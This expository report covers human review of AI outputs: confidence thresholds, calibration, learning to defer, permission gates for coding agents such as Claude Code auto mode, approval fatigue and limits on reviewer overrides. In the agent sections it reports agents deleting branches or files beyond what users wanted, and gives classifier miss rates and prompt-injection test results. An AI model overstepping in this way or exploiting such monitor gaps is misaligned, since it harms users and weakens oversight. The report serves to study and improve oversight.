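With the fallible reviewer, raising the threshold from 80% to 95% adds 250 reviews and increases the total cost by 2,000. Reviewing everything costs almost twice as much as reviewing nothing. Even with a perfect reviewer, reviewing everything costs more than reviewing only the cases below 95% confidence, because 600 of the reviews cost more than the errors they prevent.

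Yu and colleagues show that when the estimate exceeds what the reviewers can handle, the best policy is to rank cases by how much a review is expected to save and send as many from the top as the reviewers have time for. When error costs differ, the top-ranked cases are not always those with the lowest confidence. Each further review saves no more than the one before, so the first hours of review time are worth the most.

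Some researchers account for reviewers' capacity when setting the threshold. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes limits on both the share of documents that people review and the errors that remain. If no threshold meets all the limits, the system should not process documents on its own. The paper also rules out relaxing the threshold after seeing the test errors, which would make the test useless as a check. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats the cost of asking as varying with how busy the experts are. This is more realistic than a fixed c and implies that the threshold should drop when a queue builds up.

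### Obtaining a confidence score and checking it

Conventional classifiers usually output a probability with each answer. To estimate a language model's confidence, developers can look at the probabilities it assigns to its words, sample several answers and check how much they agree, or ask it for a percentage. Commercial models often don't expose word probabilities, and repeated sampling costs more, so asking for a percentage is often the practical choice.

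A team can check calibration by sorting the held-out cases into bands by confidence and comparing each band's average confidence with its share of correct answers. If an AI gave about 90% confidence to 200 cases and got 160 right, it was overconfident by about 10 percentage points in that band. The average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each band, is the expected calibration error (ECE).

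A low ECE doesn't show that an AI's confidence can identify which cases to review. An AI that is right 80% of the time and attaches 80% confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero, but a reviewer can't use identical confidence levels to choose between cases. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and failure to separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Shaikh recommends treating a high ECE as a warning and using the Brier score as the measure to improve.

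Calibration matters most around and above the threshold, and checking a high threshold takes a lot of data. Being reasonably sure that an AI errs on fewer than 1% of the cases in some band requires about 300 cases from that band with no errors. Yu and colleagues had 1,195 cases for fitting their risk estimate, about 8% of which were errors, and they say they would need a longer record to estimate risks near 1% well.

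If an AI's stated confidence is always its true probability of being right plus some amount μ, then a threshold of T on stated confidence works like a threshold of T − μ on the true probability. With a threshold of 95% and confidence that is 10 points too high, a case reaches the reviewer only if the AI's true probability of being right is below 85%. Suppose an error counts as a loss of 100 and a review as a loss of 5. A case with a true probability of 86% then skips review at an expected loss of 14, when sending it to a perfect reviewer would have meant a loss of only 5. If confidence is 10 points too low, the effective threshold is 105%, so every case goes to review.

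The bias in language models varies with the difficulty of the question, so adding μ to the threshold won't cancel it. That would work only for a constant bias, and only where the result stayed below 100%. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions, including legal reasoning puzzles, science trivia and predictions of how long a person would live. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on difficult questions and mostly underconfident on the easy science and reading questions. In the hardest version of the lifespan task, average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance of being right was 9.6%. A threshold on such scores therefore sends too few of the hard cases to a reviewer and too many of the easy ones.

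ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had Brier scores of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Five did worse than the 0.1875 that anyone would get by guessing at random among the four options and stating 25% confidence each time. The worst of all, at 0.367, was one of Google's newest models. Larger models tended to have better scores than smaller ones of the same generation, but a newer model can clearly be worse than an older one, so the check needs repeating whenever the model changes. Training can also affect the result. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be more self-consistent, cites evidence that calibration can get worse after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from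 rewards for its outputs.

Developers can often correct a miscalibrated score without retraining the AI. Platt scaling uses cases with known answers to fit an S-shaped curve that converts raw scores into probabilities. Isotonic regression does the same with a rising series of steps, which can take more varied shapes. More elaborate estimates don't necessarily help. Yu and colleagues combined six kinds of evidence about uncertainty into an estimate that ranked cases by risk slightly better than plain confidence did. But it led to higher costs (0.567 per day against 0.416), partly because it sent 44% of days to review, compared with 31% for plain confidence. Across 12 other predictive models, the six-part estimate and a simple recalibration each beat unadjusted confidence on six.

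### Language models that decide when to ask

A language model working as an agent often chooses whether to act or to ask someone, though organisations can also require approval for particular actions. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how eight models make this choice, using records of real human decisions. The four main tasks were to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment as toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher. A fifth task, on whom a self-driving car should save in a crash, served as a robustness check.

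In each scenario, the model was given a hint about how predictable the case was, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. It made a prediction, then either acted on it or passed the decision to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju generally ran 250 scenarios for each condition and plotted how often each model passed on the decision against how accurate its predictions were. They fitted a straight line to the results and defined a model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which, according to that line, it would pass on half of its decisions.

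At this stage nobody had told the models what an error or a review would cost. The basic rule can be turned around to show what cost ratio each threshold would suit:

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error, in reviews, that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
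| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would still ask a reviewer more than half the time even if its predictions were always right. Neither model size nor family predicted the threshold. Replacing GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would move it by 38 percentage points, so an organisation could sharply change its reviewers' workload by switching models within the same family. On the self-driving dilemmas, the six models tested asked in 68% to 100% of cases, and the hint mostly had little effect.

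DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated each model's confidence in its own accuracy by removing the accuracy hint and measuring how often it asked a reviewer. If a model asked 30% of the time without the hint, for example, its self-estimate was the accuracy at which it had asked 30% of the time with hints. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate of 80% was close to its true accuracy of 78%, but only because large errors cancelled out. Its self-estimate was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one toxicity condition. These figures are rough because the method infers confidence from behaviour and several models did not ask steadily less as accuracy rose.

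DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to get two of the models to take a stated penalty for errors into account. They told the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as asking a reviewer, which makes 75% the right confidence threshold. They also tried giving the models more room to reason. The table shows how often each model followed the basic rule.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
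| Original prompt | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely improved Qwen's choices unless it could also reason at length, but fine-tuning helped much more. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of asking. The trained model chose correctly in almost every case, including on the film task, which was not part of its training.

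That success depended on the hint. Without it, the trained model made up an accuracy figure, typically 75% to 85%, and did correct arithmetic on it. In the two tasks tested without the hint, its overall score fell to about 84%, and at the cost ratio of four it was right only 48% to 68% of the time. So the training taught the model to use a reliable confidence figure but not to produce one. The experiments also treat the person's decision as the truth, so they target the threshold for a perfect reviewer. Real reviewers make mistakes, so a model that hit this target exactly would ask them too often.

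### Learning to defer

A reviewer may be better than the AI at some kinds of case and worse at others, even when the confidence score is the same. A single threshold can't account for this, but learning to defer can, because it makes the choice case by case. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick explain in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) that the ideal system passes a case to a person when the person's chance of being right is at least as high as the AI's. This is the rule for a fallible reviewer with a separate q for every case and no penalty for requesting a review, although developers can add one.

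One common way to build such a system is to give the AI an extra answer, "defer". Training raises the score of the correct answer on every case, but raises the score of "defer" only on cases that the person got right. In use, the system hands a case to the person when "defer" scores at least as high as every real answer. If the developers can't change the AI, they can train a separate model that only decides who handles each case.

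For each case, the training data must contain the input, the right answer and the answer the person gave. Most organisations lack the person's answer for a large share of their cases. If people have only ever reviewed what the AI flagged, there is no record of how they would have done on the rest. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* points out that a running system has the same gap, since it receives human feedback only on the cases it passes on. Data on outcomes can't fill this gap. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) similarly argue that useful recommendations to hiring managers depend on learning where the managers make mistakes, which can't be learned from how applicants' characteristics relate to their later performance. To collect the missing data, an organisation could have its reviewers decide a random batch of cases,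 including some on which the AI is confident.

Evidence from real experts is scarce because researchers usually simulate them. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had assessed both with and without help from an AI. The dataset comes from a team led by Moehring, and the patients are probably those of the radiology experiment described earlier. The task was to say whether each of 14 conditions was present. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, radiologists alone 91.9%, and radiologists with AI help 92.3%.

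Ordinary learning to defer, which chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist, was 92.0% accurate, no better than the AI alone. Sun and colleagues added a third option, a radiologist who could see the AI's assessment. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, and the system passed 38.2% of cases to a person. The three-way version was also more accurate on two larger datasets (98.8% against 95.0%, and 96.9% against 95.3%), but there the AI and its help were simulated.

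These gains are large, but they may not hold elsewhere. Different radiologists had read different X-rays, so Sun and colleagues pooled their answers into one imaginary reader, who may behave differently from any real radiologist. The best system reached 97.5% when given only the condition in question, and adding the X-ray image didn't help. With that input alone, it can learn only which of the three options works best for each condition. An organisation might therefore get much of the benefit from a simple table of past accuracy by type of case, without a learning-to-defer system.

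Reviewers' accuracy also changes over time, so a system trained on last year's reviewers, or on the morning shift, may send the wrong cases for review. Mou and colleagues cite a mammography study of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy cases correctly identified fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Their own system tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and sends the expert fewer cases when accuracy drops. It beat ordinary learning to defer on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, but the experts were simulated. It also requires fairly prompt feedback on whether the expert was right, which is unavailable in many jobs.

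Reviewers can also save effort by assessing only part of a case. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) split the assessment of about 3,400 research papers into ten aspects, had a language model rate all of them, and added human ratings for the aspects where they would help most. This method predicted the final review score about as well as full human review, with 20% to 30% of the human input. It is also attractive for reducing overrides, because a reviewer who is asked only about one doubtful aspect has less opportunity to change the others.

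### Confident errors never reach the reviewer

The main drawback of a threshold is that nobody sees the errors above it. In the 1,000-case example, a threshold of 80% leaves 42 errors among the 850 cases that go through automatically. Reviewers would have corrected some of these. Missing those corrections is still better than reviewing all 850 cases, but this calculation assumes only 42 errors. If the AI is wrong more often than its confidence implies, the true number could be far higher, and the review log would not show it.

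Shaikh simulated this problem by making some of the small model's failures look exactly like successes. When no failures were disguised this way, the system was right 95.2% of the time and passed on 47% of its tasks. When 30% of failures were disguised, accuracy fell to 85.7% and the system passed on only 37% of its tasks. Because fewer tasks were passed on, a manager watching only the workload would have thought the AI was improving.

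An AI's confidence is particularly unreliable in conditions it wasn't trained on. When Yu and colleagues applied their Columbia River model to ten other river stations, it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days, depending on the station, but the plain confidence rule sent only 8% to 36% of days to review. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County caught wrong scores that came from a broken data feed. A confidence score calculated from the same data might well have stayed high, and a threshold would then have kept those cases from the workers who could spot the fault.

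A large medical trial illustrates the trade-off with real reviewers. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that Esperanza Elías-Cabot, of the Reina Sofía University Hospital in Spain, and colleagues studied routine mammograms from 31,301 women. Every mammogram went through two procedures in parallel. In the standard one, two radiologists read it independently. In the other, the AI declared low-risk mammograms normal without a human reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. The AI procedure reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%, according to the trial's abstract, which the French Institut national du cancer reproduces.

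The two procedures together found 252 cancers. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, 54 of these were found only by the AI procedure and 24 only by the standard one. The AI had rated 11 of those 24 as low risk, so no radiologist saw them in the AI procedure. Most of the 11 were subtle. The AI procedure found more cancers overall, but the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the threshold, because the radiologists also had the AI's help on the cases they read. The count excludes cancers that both procedures missed.

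*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a milder arrangement, tested in Germany's screening programme. The AI tagged mammograms that it was confident were normal, and radiologists still saw them but spent less time on them. Radiologists might therefore still catch a confident error, although a quick look at a case already marked as normal may not catch much. They might also still make a harmful override.

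Raising the threshold is a poor way to catch confident errors, because it sends reviewers many correct cases for each additional error, and reviewers may make the same mistake as the AI. Looking for warning signs other than confidence is more useful. Yu and colleagues added a check that measured how much each day's data differed from the AI's training data. It flagged every day at all ten new stations, so everything went to the experts. That is too expensive to continue for long, but with perfect reviewers it had the lowest cost of any policy at eight of the ten stations. Such a check still can't detect when an AI is confidently wrong about familiar-looking cases. Finding those errors requires examining a random sample of the cases that no reviewer was asked about.

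## Deciding which actions of an AI agent need approval

A confidence threshold suits a system that gives one answer per case. An AI agent carries out a task through a long series of actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money. Many agents ask a person to approve some of these actions before taking them. Denying an action is an override, so the four outcomes of a review still apply, but deciding when to ask is harder.

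Agents take so many actions that small risks add up. If each of 200 actions has an independent 0.5% chance of being a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 63%. But if a person had to approve all 200, an average of 199 would not be mistakes.

The harm from a mistake also varies greatly between actions. Under the expected-cost rule, an agent that is 99% confident may therefore be justified in deleting a temporary file without asking, but not a customer database. The harm depends largely on whether someone can undo the action, and how easily.

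An agent's confidence in an action also doesn't show that the user wanted it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a remote server. An agent can be correctly confident that such a deletion will work and still do serious damage.

### What happens when an agent asks about nearly everything

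Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these permission prompts but rejected 39% of the work plans the agent presented.

Neither the 97% for commands nor the 39% for plans shows how carefully people read, since most commands are safe and deserve approval, and people may reject a sound plan because they want something else. Anthropic therefore tested attention directly. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in a test environment. They knew it was an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run.

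The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, a classifier that judges actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Requiring both to approve would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers refused just 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve many requests stop paying close attention to them. Some of the drop may instead be because testers who got through 50 prompts were clicking quickly from the start.

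Developers might read more carefully when their own code is at risk. The experiment's published results also don't include how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked, and a company that sells long-running agents has an interest in the result. Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, and a model graded the harm.

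All this is evidence that asking for approval too often leads people to approve too much. Users rejected only 3% of permission prompts, and the testers approved actions they should have blocked. This isn't evidence of excessive overriding, so an organisation whose reviewers override too much can't assume it has the same problem.

Sending fewer prompts could make each one considerably more useful. If one prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command, people have to answer about 5,900 prompts to stop one such command at the early detection rate of 17%, and 20,000 at a rate of 5%. But even early in a session, the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so the remaining prompts also need to be easier to judge.

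People who get too many approval prompts may turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effect of the command clear.

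Reviewing code carefully doesn't seem to stop developers from approving an agent's actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). Warnings alone are therefore unlikely to prevent this behavior.

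A similar change may happen over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code submitted by agents to public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first tenth of their reviews and the last tenth. Approval of code written by people did not rise in the same projects. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of whether the agents' code had improved, which would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments.

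### Rules for each type of action

An agent can ask for approval less often if its user sets rules in advance. The user might allow it to read files, require it to ask before spending money and forbid it to delete anything. Such rules are predictable and easy to inspect, but a rule for all deletions applies equally to a scratch file and a company's records.

Users may also be reluctant to commit themselves. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and asked about the rest. The third group wrote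 their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data.

| | Asked about every action | Model screened actions | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excess actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the action came up. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group. The comparison isn't fully randomised, because Yan assigned the later recruits only to this group. The difference between this group and the screened group was also not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

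These results complicate the case for fewer prompts. The screening model cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10 while keeping the ones for all seven excess actions, yet people in that group were no better at refusing the excess actions. This may be because 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone. Both groups did far better than Anthropic's testers, possibly because Yan's prompts described each action in plain language.

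Yan's data also allow a rough check for over-intervention. When people saw every action, they denied about 6% of the necessary ones. That is roughly 22 harmful overrides against 142 helpful ones, an override precision of about 87%. They also approved 96 excess actions, so over-acceptance was again much the larger problem.

### A classifier that judges each action

Unlike a fixed rule, a classifier can take context into account. In Claude Code's auto mode, some routine actions and any that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. For the rest, the classifier looks at the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not at the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to approve something harmful. A quick first pass leans towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first flagged.

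When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for manual approvals, or stops if no user is available. A mistaken block therefore usually means that the agent has to try again, without involving the user. Cursor's coding tool works similarly. Its classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats that use it are interrupted at least once.

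Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

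Such a classifier's accuracy depends heavily on the actions it classifies. In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 routine actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

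Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to cancel "stale" jobs when some of the matching jobs belonged to other people. Auto mode missed far more of the actions it should have blocked than it did on Anthropic's ordinary traffic, though Ji and colleagues stress that the two tests are too different for a direct comparison. Only 27 of its 49 blocks were right, a precision of 55%. Agents completed 32.8% of tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks. The study tested a version from spring 2026, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier.

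One later round of changes followed a test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, used synthetic attacks. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: real cases of overstepping, and routine actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: commands planted in testers' sessions | 11% | not reported |
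| Apollo Research: synthetic attacks, after changes | 7% | not reported |
| Ji and colleagues: ambiguous requests, actions the classifier judged | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Ji and colleagues: ambiguous requests, all actions | 81.0% | 19.8% |

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in material it reads. Each model faced 720 attempts, and none succeeded against the three Claude models running auto mode. This is only weak evidence that the classifier helps, because on average just 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) agrees that a classifier is better than constant requests for approval. But Willison points out that this one still missed 11% of the planted commands, and wants more independent confirmation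 of the prompt-injection results.

### Execute, ask or refuse

A classifier that can only allow or block actions cannot properly handle one that is harmless if the user wants it and harmful otherwise. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) instead uses a small guard model to decide whether to execute each proposed action, refuse it or ask the user. The model should ask if, for example, a payment has no amount, two files match the name given, or a single action is irreversible and has a large effect. It should refuse to leak data or destroy audit records, whatever the user's preferences.

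The guard gives each option a probability. If "refuse" is the most probable, it refuses. Otherwise it compares the other two:

q = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask))

The action goes ahead if q is at or above a chosen threshold; otherwise, the guard asks the user. If the probabilities are 66% for "execute", 22% for "ask" and 12% for "refuse", q is 0.75, so the action would go ahead with a threshold of 0.68 but not with one of 0.78. Changing the threshold doesn't affect refusals, so an organisation can adjust how often the guard asks without retraining it or weakening its firmest limits.

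Moving the threshold changes two error rates. The over-ask rate is the share of actions that should go ahead but lead to a question. The under-ask rate is the share of actions that should lead to a question but go ahead. A higher threshold raises the over-ask rate and lowers the under-ask rate. Chen and colleagues define an "autonomous" setting that keeps the over-ask rate to 5% or less, a "conservative" setting that keeps the under-ask rate to 5% or less, and a balanced setting that minimizes the sum of the two. They chose the balanced threshold of 0.68 using the test cases themselves, then repeated the analysis with a threshold of 0.65 chosen on separate data.

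| Test cases | Threshold | Over-ask rate | Under-ask rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kinds of task as in training | 0.68 | 5.05% | 4.96% |
| Same kinds of task as in training | 0.65 | 4.63% | 5.12% |
| Email service not used in training | 0.68 | 16.49% | 7.69% |
| Email service not used in training | 0.65 | 13.95% | 9.68% |

The threshold that gave the best balance differed between services. It was 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for a system that tracks support requests, so a single threshold for a whole organisation would lead to too many approval requests for some services and too few for others.

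General-purpose models given the same instructions did much worse. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, had an over-ask rate of 13.5% and an under-ask rate of 14.8%. But unlike these models, Safety Sentry was trained on thousands of examples labelled under the same scheme as the test. The labels are also debatable. Two language models proposed them and the researchers checked them. Human agreement on the test set was 92%, and the remaining 8% disagreement is larger than Safety Sentry's error rates of near 5%.

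Even a guard with low error rates can ask many unnecessary questions when few actions need one. About a third of the test actions called for a question, but the share in ordinary work may be far lower. If 50 of 1,000 actions need a question, the guard at its balanced setting would ask for approval on at most 48 of those 50 and on 48 of the other 950, so at least half its questions would be unnecessary. At the error rates for the unfamiliar email service, more than three quarters would be unnecessary. An organisation should therefore measure what share of the guard's questions are useful on its own agents' actions.

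### Approval based on effects and reversibility

People often can't tell from a command's wording what it will do. The same "clean" command can delete only temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on how each project defines it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in real products show only the raw command. A plan, or a "diff" showing exactly what would change in a file, gives people much more to judge. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve several risky types of action without close review. This is only an association, but it suggests that a better prompt might make people more attentive.

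Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe a system called Caper that tries out each command before it is approved. Caper saves the state of an isolated workspace, runs the command there without network access and records the important effects, such as deleted files or attempted connections. A language model then compares these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the saved state and tells the agent why the command was rejected.

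The October 2026 evaluation compared Caper with six existing systems. On 682 coding tasks that carried a risk of harm, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with the other systems and 19.7% with no approval. On 102 tasks where the command's wording concealed the harm, 7.8% ended in harm with Caper and 35.3% to 94.1% with the others. The version of auto mode tested used an OpenAI model as its classifier, so its results (14.8% and 62.7%) may not match those of Anthropic's own service.

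Caper also blocked few safe commands. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks had a safe twin with the same request and the same command, and Caper blocked 1.0% of these twins. Without the record of effects, the same language model blocked 61.8% of them, and it blocked just as many when given only a prediction of the effects. The record of what a command actually did allowed the model to tell dangerous commands from safe ones.

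Whether an action can be undone also helps decide if it needs approval. If the system can easily restore the previous state, the agent can proceed and a person can review the result later, perhaps along with many others. Sending an email, publishing data or paying a bill can't be undone this way, so those are the actions to ask about first. Caper's undo covers only its own workspace, so it has to cut off the network during the trial run. A command may also behave differently when it runs again elsewhere. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action.

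### Whether people can still judge the actions they see

Better approval gates leave people with fewer decisions, but often harder ones. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the design of current agents erodes the abilities those decisions require. Users must do their own task while following a long stream of plans, commands and results that arrives faster than they can read it. As the agent does more, they practise the work less and lose track of what is going on. When a decision does reach them, they are poorly prepared to make it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

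Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, hasty approvals will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Later users will find it even harder to notice problems.

They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise. They accept that better tools are necessary but doubt that these can make up for long sessions or a reviewer who lacks the right skills. Their evidence for lasting damage is weaker than their evidence for inattention. It relies heavily on self-reports, studies of other kinds of automation and early findings about people who write essays with AI, so it doesn't establish how quickly people who supervise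 agents lose their skills.

Their proposals include asking for explicit verification only before consequential actions, grouping related actions into one review, rotating reviewers, and having them regularly do the work without AI. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break or retraining. An organisation could use such errors, as Anthropic's experiment did, to find out how many prompts its own reviewers can review before they stop noticing danger, and set a limit below that number.

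## Limiting how far a reviewer may depart from the AI

Thresholds and approval rules determine which decisions reach a person. An organisation can also limit what the person may do with those decisions by refusing changes below a minimum size, capping the size of changes, offering a shortlist of permitted answers, or requiring a second person's signature. Each limit relies on an assumption about which overrides cause harm.

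| Limit | Assumption about harmful overrides | Helpful overrides at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | They are small tweaks with little behind them | Small corrections that were right |
| Maximum size | They are large departures from the AI | Large corrections based on facts the AI lacks |
| Shortlist | They choose answers the AI rates as very unlikely | Right answers that the AI rates as very unlikely |
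| Second signature | A colleague would reject them | Good overrides that the colleague rejects or the reviewer never proposes |

A minimum and a maximum size for reviewers' departures from the AI are based on opposite assumptions, and there is evidence for both. The better choice depends largely on whether reviewers know things the AI doesn't.

### Refusing small changes

Small adjustments achieved little and often did damage in the four-company forecasting data, so banning them looks sensible. *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems* (Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues, 2011) tested such a ban on 130 business students in Sydney. Each student played a forecaster at a manufacturer that supplies supermarkets and made 41 monthly forecasts of demand for one product. The screen showed past demand, a statistical forecast for the next month, the estimated effects of past promotions and a message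 board.

In 9 of the 41 months, a supermarket ran a sales promotion. These promotions appeared on the message board, but the statistical forecast did not account for them. In 7 other months, the board contained only rumours and hunches, such as a prediction that heavy rain would hurt sales. The remaining 25 months were ordinary. The best policy was to adjust the forecast for promotions and otherwise leave it alone.

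Goodwin and colleagues randomly assigned the students to three groups:

- The control group could adjust any forecast by any amount.
- For the restriction group, the system refused adjustments of 31 units or less when demand was fairly steady, and 51 or less when it was erratic. These limits came from the usual random variation in demand and still left room to adjust for promotions. After a refusal, the student could enter a larger change or accept the statistical forecast.
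- The guidance group got a warning when they tried to adjust a forecast in a month without a promotion, or left one alone in a month with a promotion. They could click a button to go ahead anyway.

The table shows the average percentage error. Goodwin and colleagues measured it against the underlying signal, which is demand before they added random noise, because nobody could have predicted the noise.

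| | Statistical forecast alone | Control | Restriction | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary months | 19.6% | 22.9% | 24.7% | 22.8% |
| Rumour months | 22.4% | 26.3% | 33.5% | 25.4% |
| Promotion months | 30.2% | 22.7% | 28.9% | 23.5% |
| All months | 22.4% | 23.4% | 27.1% | 23.4% |

The control group adjusted too often. Its adjustments helped a lot in promotion months, but they reduced accuracy so much in the other 32 months that the overall result was worse than the statistical forecast. If the group had adjusted only in promotion months, with the same accuracy, its average error would have been about 20.8%, better than any result in the bottom row.

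The ban raised the error from 23.4% to 27.1%, partly because people got round it by making their changes larger. The percentages that Goodwin and colleagues report imply that the system blocked 169 changes, and that students dropped 79 of them and enlarged the other 90. Of the 56 enlarged changes in months without a promotion, 48 made the forecast less accurate.

Those 90 changes made up only 5% of the group's forecasts, so they are unlikely to explain the whole increase. Refusals became rarer as the experiment went on, which suggests students learned to enter a large enough change the first time. When they adjusted a forecast, they changed it by 31.2% on average, compared with 23.2% in the control group.

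The ban also discouraged adjustments that were needed. In promotion months the restriction group tried to adjust 64.9% of forecasts, compared with 76.0% in the control group. It isn't clear why, since the limits allowed for promotions. The restriction group's adjustments cut the error in those months by only 1.3 percentage points, against 7.5 for the control group's.

The ban restricted changes by size, but the harm probably depended on how much people knew. Making someone with only a hunch choose between a large change and no change doesn't give them any more information.

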